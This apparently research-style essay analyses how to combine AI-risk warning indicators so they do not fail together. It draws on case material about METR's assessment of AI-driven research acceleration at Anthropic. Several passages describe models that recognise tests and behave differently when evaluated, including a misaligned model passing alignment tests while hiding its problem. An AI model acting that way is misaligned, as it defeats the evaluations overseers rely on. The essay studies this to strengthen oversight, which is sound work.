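Incident reports require something to go wrong first. This is tolerable for frequent, limited harms, because early cases can warn of later ones, but it is a poor way to learn about a rare catastrophe. An empty database also gives only limited reassurance. If a million independent uses of AI lead to no reported harm, the usual 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about three per million. If people notice and report only one harm in ten, the limit is about 30 per million. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could cause thousands of such harms at a rate this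 evidence can't rule out.

| Condition | If false, tends toward | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm and connects it to AI | Miss | Later searches of logs turn up old incidents |
| Those who know report it promptly | Miss | Long gaps between the date of the event and the date of the report |
| Reporting habits and news coverage stay steady | Either | Voluntary and mandatory counts move differently |
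| The number of uses is known | Either | Counts rise in step with adoption |
| Small harms come before large ones | Miss | Possibly none before the first large harm |

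## Choosing a combination with few shared assumptions

Once a team has audited the five methods, it can compare their conditions to see which methods would fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes this comparison for seven alignment techniques, which developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. It considers seven failure modes, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that only pretends to share human goals. Three techniques that need few extra resources and fit today's standard training shared five of the seven failure modes. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which developers directly alter a model's internal activity, shared only one clear weakness. Dung and Mai call their judgments exploratory. They conclude that a technique with unusual weaknesses often deserves more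 research effort than a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

Comparing particular pairs is worthwhile because averages hide large differences between them. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) paired each Virginia program with each California program from Knight and Leveson's set of 27. Only 36 of the 162 pairs ever had both programs fail on the same input. In 54 of the other 126 pairs, both programs were faulty but never failed together.

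### The assumption table

The table lists assumptions that at least two methods need directly. A method gets a mark if a false assumption would make its result wrong, and a single event must be able to cause all the failures marked in a row. Hidden AI use can distort both an uplift trial and an incident count, but participants who cheat in a trial are unrelated to criminals who conceal their tools, so the trial has no mark in that row. Brackets show assumptions that experts inherit from the benchmarks they read.

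| Assumption | If false, tends toward | Benchmark | Uplift trial | Usage data | Experts | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone thought of the danger in advance | Miss | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| The model does its best when people test it | Miss | ✓ | ✓ | | (✓) | |
| Test tasks resemble real ones | False alarm | ✓ | ✓ | | (✓) | |
| More output of the kind counted means more real value | False alarm | ✓ | | ✓ | (✓) | |
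| People have learned to use what the model can do | Miss | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| AI's part in the work or harm is visible | Miss | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| AI does not improve sharply before the result arrives | Miss | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Language models label the records correctly | Either | | | ✓ | | ✓ |

Three methods assume that a model does its best when tested, which is hard to check. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. That strategy then shapes all the evidence, which limits what any number of tests can reveal together. Running a trial as well as a benchmark would not raise that limit if the model recognized both as tests.

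Errors in counting output are harder to notice, because the count itself can be accurate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that operational data fail when people use them to support claims they weren't collected to support. For example, a company may record merged code to manage its projects, and an outsider may read the total as a measure of research speed.

The last row depends on how organizers run the methods. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to sort reports from the AI Incident Database into five classifications, with a pilot study to compare eight models against expert reviewers. Researchers already use language models to label job tasks, so one bias could distort both the incident and the task data. Organizers could spread the problem further by replacing human experts with simulated ones. Jackson and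 colleagues discuss this option but warn of circularity, since the estimates would come from the same kind of system that people are trying to assess.

### Ranking the ten pairs

With five methods, a team would ideally estimate how strongly errors are correlated in each of the ten pairs. Jackson and colleagues found that most risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified. They also caution that modeling every dependence can add numbers so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. Counting shared assumptions is cruder, but everyone can see and dispute the inputs.

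| Pair | Shared assumptions | Shared assumptions that can cause a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and incident reports | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmark and usage data | 1 | 0 |
| Experts and incident reports | 1 | 1 |
| Usage data and experts | 2 | 1 |
| Uplift trial and usage data | 2 | 2 |
| Uplift trial and incident reports | 2 | 2 |
| Benchmark and uplift trial | 3 | 2 |
| Benchmark and experts | 4 | 2 |
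| Uplift trial and experts | 4 | 3 |
| Usage data and incident reports | 4 | 4 |

Benchmarks and incident reports share the fewest assumptions because evaluators set the conditions of a benchmark, while incidents arise from real use. Usage data and incident reports share the most because both depend on people using AI and on someone noticing. If a few skilled criminals run a downloaded model on their own computers, no developer's log will show it, and investigators may see only an ordinary break-in.

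The right-hand column matters more for a warning system. Benchmarks and usage data both assume that more output means more value, and when that assumption fails, both tend to give inflated results. This could make both raise a false alarm, but it would not cause both to miss a real problem.

The marks are judgments, and some could reasonably go the other way. Benchmarks have no mark for sharp improvement because evaluators can test a new model within days, but if models improved fast enough, one could pass a benchmark's ceiling before anyone writes harder tasks. With that mark added, the pair of benchmarks and incident reports would share one assumption and tie for first place with the pair of experts and incident reports. Jackson and colleagues point to another possible row. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, fewer attacks will happen without it, and researchers will lose the baseline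 for judging how much it adds. Researchers running uplift trials already struggle to find people willing to work without AI, so uplift trials and incident reports would share a third assumption.

The experts' position depends most on who is on the panel. If they relied on their own evidence instead of benchmark scores, the bracketed marks would disappear, and benchmarks and experts would share one assumption instead of four. But network defenders who judge AI from the attacks they see would be assuming that attackers have learned to use the tools and that AI's part in the attacks is visible, so experts and incident reports would share three assumptions instead of one.

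Counting also treats every assumption as equally likely to fail. Suppose one pair shares a single assumption with a 10% chance of being false, and another shares three, each with a 2% chance. If the three are independent, at least one fails about 6% of the time, so the second pair is safer even though it shares more assumptions. A team with evidence about particular assumptions should weight them by how likely they are to fail. For example, the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 is a good reason to give the row on sharp improvement more weight than the others.

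### Three benchmarks against three unlike methods

Suppose a developer can run three indicators. It could choose three benchmarks that each miss 20% of dangerous developments, with 15 of those percentage points due to one shared cause, such as a model that holds back when tested. Or it could choose a benchmark, an uplift trial and incident reports that each miss 30%, with only 3 points due to a shared cause. These rates are invented, and they make each indicator in the mixed set less reliable on its own than each one in the benchmark set.

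When the shared cause is absent, each benchmark misses 5 ÷ 85, or 5.9%, of developments, and each unlike method misses 27 ÷ 97, or 27.8%. Treating those remaining misses as independent gives

three benchmarks all miss: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ = 15.0%

three unlike methods all miss: 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.278³ = 5.1%

If one signal is enough to trigger action, the set of different methods misses about a third as many dangerous developments as the three benchmarks, even though each method is worse on its own. With the shared cause still at 3 points, each method could miss 51% of developments before the set did as badly as the benchmarks.

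Now suppose the developer acts only when at least two indicators signal. It then fails to act whenever two or more miss. With *c* for the shared cause and *r* for the remaining miss rate,

P(no action) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × [3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³]

This comes to 16% for the benchmarks and 21% for the unlike methods. The ranking reverses because two ordinary misses are now enough to block the alarm, and the unlike methods have many more of them. To match the benchmarks under this rule, the unlike methods would each need a miss rate of about 25% or less.

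The choice of combination also affects false alarms. Suppose every indicator gives a false alarm in 10% of the periods when there is no danger. The indicators that use different methods do so independently, while half of each benchmark's false alarms have a shared cause.

| Signals needed | Misses, benchmarks | Misses, unlike methods | False alarms, benchmarks | False alarms, unlike methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
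| One of three | 15% | 5% | 19% | 27% |
| Two of three | 16% | 21% | 6% | 3% |
| All three | 29% | 64% | 5% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three benchmarks to signal, instead of one, adds few misses because most of their misses happen together. Requiring all three adds more. With the three dissimilar methods, each additional signal required causes many more misses but far fewer false alarms.

Nobody has measured the 15 points, but existing benchmarks have a lot in common. Of the 40 behavioral benchmarks for AI agents reviewed in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 34 run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that stands in for the real one. Three picked at random would all be sandboxed 61% of the time. Their scores might not agree, since the review also found that different benchmarks rank the same models in contradictory ways, but all three could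 still miss a skill that appears only outside a sandbox.

### Alarm rules

Combining different methods helps most when one signal is enough to start an investigation, because adding a method then cannot increase misses. Popov and colleagues note that with a two-out-of-three vote among equally good channels, diversity guarantees an improvement only if each channel has less than a 50% chance of being inadequate.

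With a false-alarm rate of 27% per period, a developer that acts on one signal and reads its indicators every quarter would have about one false alarm a year. That would be intolerable if each one halted a release, but it is a modest burden if each one starts a few weeks of checking. The developer can therefore use one signal to open an investigation and base the release decision on the findings.

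Suppose investigators confirm 90% of real dangers and wrongly confirm 10% of false alarms. The unlike methods miss 5.1% of dangers and the investigators dismiss a tenth of the rest, so the developer fails to act on 15% of dangers. It also acts needlessly in 2.7% of quiet periods. Requiring two signals instead of investigating leads to needless action almost equally often but misses 21% of dangers. Investigation would be the better choice unless investigators missed more than about 17% of the real dangers brought to them.

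The investigators have to gather new evidence for this to work. If they only check whether a second indicator has also signaled, they are back to the two-out-of-three rule. The right check depends on which method raised the alarm. After a benchmark signal, they can look for leaked answers and have people review the model's work. After a jump in usage data, they can check whether the counting rule changed. An uplift trial is worth repeating, since *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence from the social and behavioral sciences that replications find effects less than half as large, on average, as the original studies.

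Which shared assumptions matter also depends on the alarm rule. If one signal is enough to raise the alarm, a false assumption can block the alarm from a set of three methods only if all three depend on it. Four of the ten possible sets have no such assumption in the table: benchmarks, uplift trials and usage data; benchmarks, uplift trials and incident reports; benchmarks, incident reports and usage data; and benchmarks, incident reports and experts. If two signals are required, a false assumption can block the alarm when any two of the methods depend on it. Every set has some assumptions like this, and the set of benchmarks, experts and incident reports has the fewest that can cause a miss, with three.

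### Varied benchmarks as a substitute

Running different kinds of methods is harder than running benchmarks, so a developer might instead try to make its benchmarks differ more from one another. One popular step is to keep some of them private, which stops companies from training on the questions. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined this choice with a simulated market.

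The simulation has six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, news media and 51 groups of customers, and runs for 40 rounds. Each company has a true level of ability in six areas, including reasoning, coding, knowledge and safety. Each of 13 benchmarks scores companies using hidden weights for these areas. Companies estimate the weights from their own scores and invest accordingly, while customers' satisfaction depends on a company's true ability in the areas they need. The researchers measured the gap between a company's benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. They ran one version in which language models made the decisions for the companies, regulator and funders, and another in which fixed rules made them.

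Switching from public to private benchmarks shrank the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning). The gap widened on the same three in all ten runs with language models. For example, the clinical gap widened because the private version gave more credit for general reasoning, although the benchmark mainly tests medical knowledge. Companies had invested heavily in reasoning because other benchmarks rewarded it, so their clinical scores rose although customers were no better served. When the private versions kept the public weights, the consistent pattern disappeared.

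Secrecy therefore protected the benchmarks from one error but exposed some of them to another. The same pattern of investment also influenced all 13, and the error showed only when they were compared with customer satisfaction, a different kind of measurement. Changing which benchmarks the simulation started with also changed which gaps widened, and Dave and colleagues conclude that no suite of benchmarks is neutral.

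The simulation is weak evidence about real markets because the researchers chose the benchmark weights and customers' needs themselves, and they offer the results as hypotheses for others to test. They compared benchmark designs, so the work does not show how a mix of benchmarks, trials and incident reports would perform. Researchers could test that in a similar simulation by planting a dangerous ability in one company's model and recording which methods detect it first.

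### How the question changes the ranking

The ranking assumes that every method can answer the question in time. For some dangers, that removes the best pairs.

Incident reports are nearly useless as an early warning of biological misuse, because the first serious incident could be a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets only an upper limit on the risk. Usage data are weak too, since the very few users who matter would hide their activity. That leaves benchmarks, uplift trials and expert judgment, which all depend on the same three assumptions, so the portfolio for one of the worst dangers is among the least diverse.

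A team can improve the combination by choosing the experts carefully. Biologists who judge AI by watching novices in a laboratory would not rely on the benchmarks' assumptions, and all three methods would then share only the assumption that someone had thought of the danger.

The trial should also carry more weight than the benchmark. Kaur calculates how far a clean result can shift belief between the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers once in 1,000 prompts and the hypothesis that it does so once in 2,000. A test of 520 prompts with no harmful answer multiplies the odds of the riskier hypothesis by 0.77, so someone who began at 50% would end at about 44%. If dangerous models fail a test 90% of the time and safe models fail it 10% of the time, passing it once shifts belief as much as a clean run of about 4,400 ordinary prompts. Kaur's rates are illustrative, but they suggest that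 evaluators should spend effort on tests that separate dangerous models from safe ones before adding more questions.

**Automated AI research.** Usage data rank higher here because the relevant users are the developer's own staff. They adopt new models quickly, and the developer can see its own logs, so two assumptions that weaken usage data elsewhere are likely to hold. Benchmarks and internal usage data become the best pair, but they share one assumption, that more output means more value, and this is the main point in dispute about AI research. Both could give a warning because AI writes large amounts of checkable code, even though the difficult thinking goes no faster.

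An uplift trial can serve as the third method if experienced researchers judge the results. If the results are scored automatically, as in METR's pilot, the trial would depend on the same assumption as the other two methods. Incident reports add little to this question, since nobody would report faster research as a harm in itself.

**Harm to users.** Incident reports work well for frequent, limited harms, and benchmarks work better for these than for rare harms. Kaur calculates that if a model gives harmful answers to either 1 in 100 prompts or 1 in 200, then 458 prompts without a harmful answer shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate. Benchmarks and incident reports therefore remain the best pair.

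Usage data and incident reports are the worst pair to use as backups for each other, but a team still needs both to calculate a rate of harm. The team should not count the usage figures as a separate source of reassurance. It also should not rely on voluntary reports alone, because Abraham and colleagues found almost no agreement between a public database and mandatory records.

When a danger is new, nobody may know which method suits it. Suppose method A has a 5% chance of being unsuitable and method B a 50% chance, but two teams cannot tell which is which. If the organizers require one of each, both methods are unsuitable 2.5% of the time. If each team chooses for itself and picks A 70% of the time, both teams end up with an unsuitable method 3.4% of the time. Under Popov and colleagues' formula, free choice becomes safer only if the teams pick A more than 76% of the time. Even this calculation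 favors free choice, because it treats two uses of the same method as independent, when teams that both chose A could easily share its flaw.

### Methods without a common scale

A benchmark gives a score, an uplift trial gives a percentage of time saved, and an incident database gives a count of incidents. Someone could object that these results cannot corroborate one another, because nobody knows how many benchmark points equal a 20% time saving.

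Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a broader version of the objection, arguing that AI capability has no scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If time horizon measured capability in equal steps, that single update would have been a larger advance than all the progress before it. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

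Lewis also doubts that two overall measures of AI progress confirm each other. Time horizons and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines about 50 benchmarks, both show progress speeding up in 2024. The newer tasks in both probably separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the older tasks did, which would bend both curves upward even if ability grew steadily. Lewis acknowledges that this explanation is unproven, but it shows how two indices built from similar tests could share an error.

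The objection is strongest against averages, because the choice of unit can change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose a team sets alarm levels at a 16-hour time horizon and a 30% saving in working time, then averages each model's progress toward the two levels. Model X has a horizon of four hours and saves 24%. Model Y has a horizon of 14 hours and saves 12%. If the team measures time horizon in hours, Y averages 64% and X averages 53%. If it counts doublings from one minute instead, X averages 80% and Y averages 69%.

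Separate thresholds avoid this because they only require values to be in the right order. A model with a horizon above 16 hours is above that level whether the team counts in hours or doublings. Lewis likewise recommends arguing about specific questions in their own units, and suggests judging the cybersecurity risk from AI by measures such as incidents, insurance premiums and counts of software flaws.

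In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart monitored indicators such as exports, the real exchange rate and the money supply relative to reserves. An indicator that passed its own threshold signaled a possible currency crisis within 24 months. Researchers choose each threshold separately to balance missed crises against false signals, according to the Bank of England's *Leading indicators of balance of payments crises*. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison tested an extended version of the system at the US Federal Reserve. It predicted some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses.

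Unlike the economists, who had many past crises from which to set their thresholds, AI evaluators have almost no dangerous developments to use, so they have to work backward from the danger. If the concern is that novices could carry out a laboratory procedure, the trial's threshold is the success rate that would be alarming, and the benchmark's threshold is the score at which a model could plausibly help novices enough to reach that rate. Both thresholds have to refer to the same level of danger. If the benchmark's threshold marks help for a trained biologist and the trial's marks help for a novice, a result below one threshold is little evidence about the other indicator, even though each is correct.

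Converting each kind of evidence into an estimate of harm, as Murray and colleagues propose, would put all the evidence in one unit. But every method would then depend on the same model of how harm happens, so a mistake in that model could make all the indicators fail together.

The conversion can also fail when every study is sound. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a benchmark score predicts how often AI systems make errors in drafts, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors across all the systems. Suppose system A makes 100 errors and system B, which has the better score, makes 20. The reviewers catch 108 of the 120. If all 12 missed errors are B's, B leaves 12 errors in the finished work and A leaves none. An analyst who multiplied each system's errors by 10% would have expected ten from A and two from B.

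## Finding the shared causes that remain

The assumption table compares methods in general, so it has no row for who supplied the numbers, who analyzed them or which attacker the designers had in mind. Those depend on how a particular team builds its set of indicators. A benchmark and a staff survey share few assumptions, but if one company runs both, its choices affect both. After choosing its methods, a team therefore also needs to check for shared causes of failure that can remain when the methods differ.

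| Shared cause | Question for each indicator | Methods most likely to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier of data | Who holds the original records, and could they alter or withhold them? | Trials and surveys that evaluators run themselves |
| One threat model | Which attacker, with which skills, does the indicator watch for? | Incident reports and usage data, if someone reads them without fixed categories |
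| One group of analysts | Who chose the method, analyzed the results and wrote the conclusion? | Any method that a separate team repeats |
| One generation of AI models | Which models wrote the tasks, labeled the records or checked the calculations? | Measurements that people grade |
| Systems that recognize a test | Could the system tell the measurement from ordinary use? | Usage and economic data, incident reports |

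The answers should name specific companies, teams or models. If the same one appears beside most of the indicators, it is a possible common cause and should be tested.

### Five kinds of evidence from one company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, used about as many kinds of evidence as an assessment of one developer can. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also lists staff surveys.

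METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The public case for this conclusion relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 that index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9.

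These kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Interviewees may flatter their employer and models may reach a benchmark's maximum score, but neither problem affects a headcount. But nearly all the evidence came from Anthropic. The company scored its own unreleased models, kept the personnel records and employed the people METR interviewed. It could also decline individual requests, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models to try them.

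The formula for a panel of experts shows how much a shared supplier could matter. If the errors in five kinds of evidence have a correlation of 0.5, the five together are only as accurate as 1.7 independent kinds. At a correlation of 0.8, they are only as accurate as 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for Anthropic's records.

METR did make one comparison that included other developers' models, and it found a smaller acceleration of 1.4 times. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores misleading. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores, suggests instead that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate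 its index compared with Epoch AI's own tests.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

### Redactions and an alarm that may have passed unnoticed

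Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR states that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Another analyst might have interpreted it differently, but outside analysts cannot see it.

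As safeguards, METR took no payment, kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. The direction of any remaining bias is unclear because Anthropic has reasons to err both ways. A high figure would support its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called in September for the industry to slow down, while a low one would keep the company below its own alarm level.

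In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

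In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the assessment, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

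The index's confidence interval runs from well below two to well above it, so it is unclear whether the pace has doubled. This evidence triggers an alarm if a company raises one whenever it can't rule out a doubling, but not if the company waits for proof. METR published its review almost four months after July 15, long enough for time horizons to double at their current rate.

People outside Anthropic could not have raised the alarm. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of public models are consistent with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and an otherwise steady pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and Anthropic supplies those scores.

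### Whether AI or extra computing power caused the speed-up

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also use compute to run experiments. If AI helps them produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test those ideas. Tadepalli applies a model by Ryan Greenblatt with exponents of 0.55 for researchers' labor and 0.45 for R&D compute, the same as in the rule of thumb that Kwa cites.

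Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, and the company also multiplies its experimental compute by *K*. Progress then speeds up by *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, or *K*. On a logarithmic scale, AI's direct help supplies 55% of the increase and the added compute supplies 45%. Applying these shares to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI's direct help and 36% for compute, which leaves 20% for other causes.

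The result depends on how closely computing kept pace. If the company multiplied its experimental compute by *K*ᵃ, then

AI's share = 80% × 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45*a*)

With *a* = 0.5, compute doubles when researchers become four times as productive, and AI's share is 57%. The share is below half only when *a* exceeds about 0.73. Tadepalli's assumption that compute fully kept pace also requires the price of extra compute to stay constant, which is unlikely when a company has to take chips from customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, Tadepalli calculates that AI would get 80% of the combined credit only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5 times with each doubling of compute.

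Both percentages could be right, because they measure different things. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra computing power, so removing AI would remove both effects and most of the acceleration. If a government instead froze experimental compute and left AI alone, only AI's direct help would remain, so Tadepalli's figure is the useful one for that policy.

Anthropic also holds the records that could settle how far compute kept pace. METR had planned to check how the company splits its compute between capability and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The split would have given outsiders some view of the allocation, though not of how much went to experiments. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly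 $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but this total does not show what share went to experiments or whether that share rose after October 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how the company allocates compute, which would help if outsiders can verify it.

Tadepalli's calculation and Kwa's estimate of overall progress have a shared cause of error, since a mistake in those exponents would distort both. Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on that equation.

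### One attacker in every biology indicator

A threat model is an account of who might cause a harm, with what skills and by what route. For biological weapons, the usual one is a novice who gets expert help from AI. A May 2026 review found 11 trials that compared people with and without a language model on biology tasks. The ones it found in a wet laboratory, where people handle real materials, tested only novices, not experts or even people with some training. Experts took part only in written or computer-based trials, most of them run by the models' developers. The search was not systematic and could have missed a trial, but the gap is wide enough to matter.

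There are good practical reasons to test novices. They are far more numerous than experts and much cheaper to recruit, and laboratory trials need time and safety precautions. But the choice of participants determines which danger a trial can detect.

Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If AI raises the chance at every step to 60%, the novice completes the procedure 0.6% of the time, and a trial with 50 people in each group would probably record no successes in either. Now suppose an experienced biologist gets nine steps right 95% of the time but the last only 10% of the time, so the overall chance is 6%. If AI raises the chance at the last step to 50%, the overall chance rises to 32%. Indicators that all measure novices' success would not detect this increase.

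An uplift trial with novices, a benchmark whose alarm level is set where a model could help a novice, and a panel asked to predict when novices will succeed can all miss this development because all three consider only novices. Adding biologists who watch novices in the laboratory would make the panel less dependent on benchmarks, but their judgments would still be based on novices. A wet-lab trial of experienced biologists, using a harmless procedure that needs similar skills, would add a second threat model to the set.

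### How one expert exercise can fix what every indicator looks for

A threat model can also spread through a formal exercise. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way to choose early warning signs of major advances in AI. Experts list milestones on the way to the event that concerns them. They then draw a causal graph, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first allows progress on the second. The milestones that many others depend on become the warning signs, or "canaries".

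Unlike a survey of dates, the method records the experts' reasoning, so others can dispute individual arrows in the graph. But the graph leaves out any milestone that nobody named. Suppose a panel on biological risk puts "gives a novice a correct protocol" at the center of its graph and never mentions "helps an experienced biologist work out why an experiment failed". Benchmark designers then write questions about protocols, trial organizers recruit novices, and forecasters estimate when the canary will arrive. An incident form may have a box for protocols and none for troubleshooting. All four methods then depend on what one panel thought to include, much as separate programming teams can all implement the same faulty specification.

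Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype and consider the choice of experts crucial. For progress toward human-level machine intelligence, they would combine computer scientists with philosophers, developmental psychologists and specialists in animal cognition. They would also ask the experts about their own work. A machine learning researcher knows the limits of today's methods better than the full route to a distant goal. The organizers can turn each of those limits into a milestone.

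Organizers can estimate how many milestones a panel missed by running a second panel separately and applying a technique that biologists use to count animals. If one panel names 20 milestones, the other names 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The panels named 25 between them, so about five are still missing. The estimate assumes that the panels think independently. If both recruited from the same departments and 14 milestones were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 21, the same number they had named between them, so they would appear to have missed nothing.

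### The same analysts and the same AI models

METR produces the time-horizon measurements, the developer trials and the assessment of Anthropic, so these three indicators all depend on one organization's judgment. In September METR (2026) also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, relying mainly on scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Agreement between the September evaluation and the November assessment would add little evidence, because the same analysts worked on both and Anthropic supplied information for both.

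Bot Mutiny reports two pressures that METR itself disclosed. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz notes, however, that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

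News coverage can make one analysis look like several. On the day METR published its assessment, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica and Bot Mutiny described the same assessment the next day, so all three accounts relied on one measurement.

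The AI models used to produce indicators can be a less visible shared cause. Kwa (2026) states that Claude, but no second human, checked the mathematics behind the estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic. The estimate's main input also came from Anthropic. For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR free tokens to use its models, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. Those models therefore helped analyze evidence about Anthropic's own systems. An ordinary mistake is more likely than deliberate distortion, but readers of a finished report would see neither.

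Switching to a rival's model may help less than expected, because Ron and colleagues found coding agents built on different models making the same geometric error. Having a person recheck a random sample offers better protection. If 60 rechecked labels or calculations contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 5%, though that bound covers only mistakes the person can recognize.

### Systems that recognize a test

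According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A November study listed in METR's *Notes* used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment (how a model chooses to behave) and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often by noticing that an environment looked fake or that a task was a trap.

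A misaligned model could behave well in alignment tests and still try its best on capability tests. A capability benchmark would then be accurate, but every alignment test would miss the same problem.

Usage data, economic data and incident reports are unaffected by this cause because they record ordinary use. Uplift trials are partly affected. Work that a participant brings from a real project shows few signs of being a test, whereas a fixed task that dozens of people submit in the same form looks more like one. Experts are affected to the extent that they rely on test results.

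### Tests that expose a hidden common cause

The checklist finds only causes that someone thinks to ask about. A team can look for others by changing something it controls and recording which indicators move. For example, a developer could make its coding assistant write wordier programs for a month without making it more useful. The amount of merged code should rise, but the time researchers need for a set task should not change. If staff also report faster work in the survey, they are probably judging their speed by the amount of code they see, so the survey and the code count share a cause.

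The opposite experiment is to introduce a real improvement deliberately. The developer could give a better model to a random half of its researchers and to the other half later. The 1.8-times speed-up in METR's fixed-task pilot gives organizers a rough idea of how large the difference might be. An indicator that does not detect such an improvement would probably also miss an unplanned one.

Sometimes a real change in AI development tests the indicators. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its Capabilities Index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Both indicators responded, which is good evidence that they can detect this kind of change but weak evidence that they are independent, because a training method that mainly improved performance on checkable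 tasks would have moved both. The six-month gap also shows that two working indicators can date the same change differently.

Analysts can also look for shared causes in past errors. Suppose two indicators have each made eight quarterly estimates, later corrected, and both were wrong in the same direction seven times. If each error were independently as likely to be high as low, seven or more matches would happen only 3.5% of the time. But if each indicator reads low 80% of the time for separate reasons, seven or more matches would happen about 22% of the time. The analyst can subtract each indicator's average error and check whether the remaining errors still move together. A steady tendency to read low is dangerous even if the causes are separate, because both warnings would come late.

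The corrections have to come from another source. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That forecast and the expectations of METR's own team were too low compared with METR's estimate. But if Anthropic's index is inflated, some of this apparent error comes from the index.

Replacing the supplier and the analysts separately shows which of them a result depends on. For the acceleration at Anthropic, the available combinations are:

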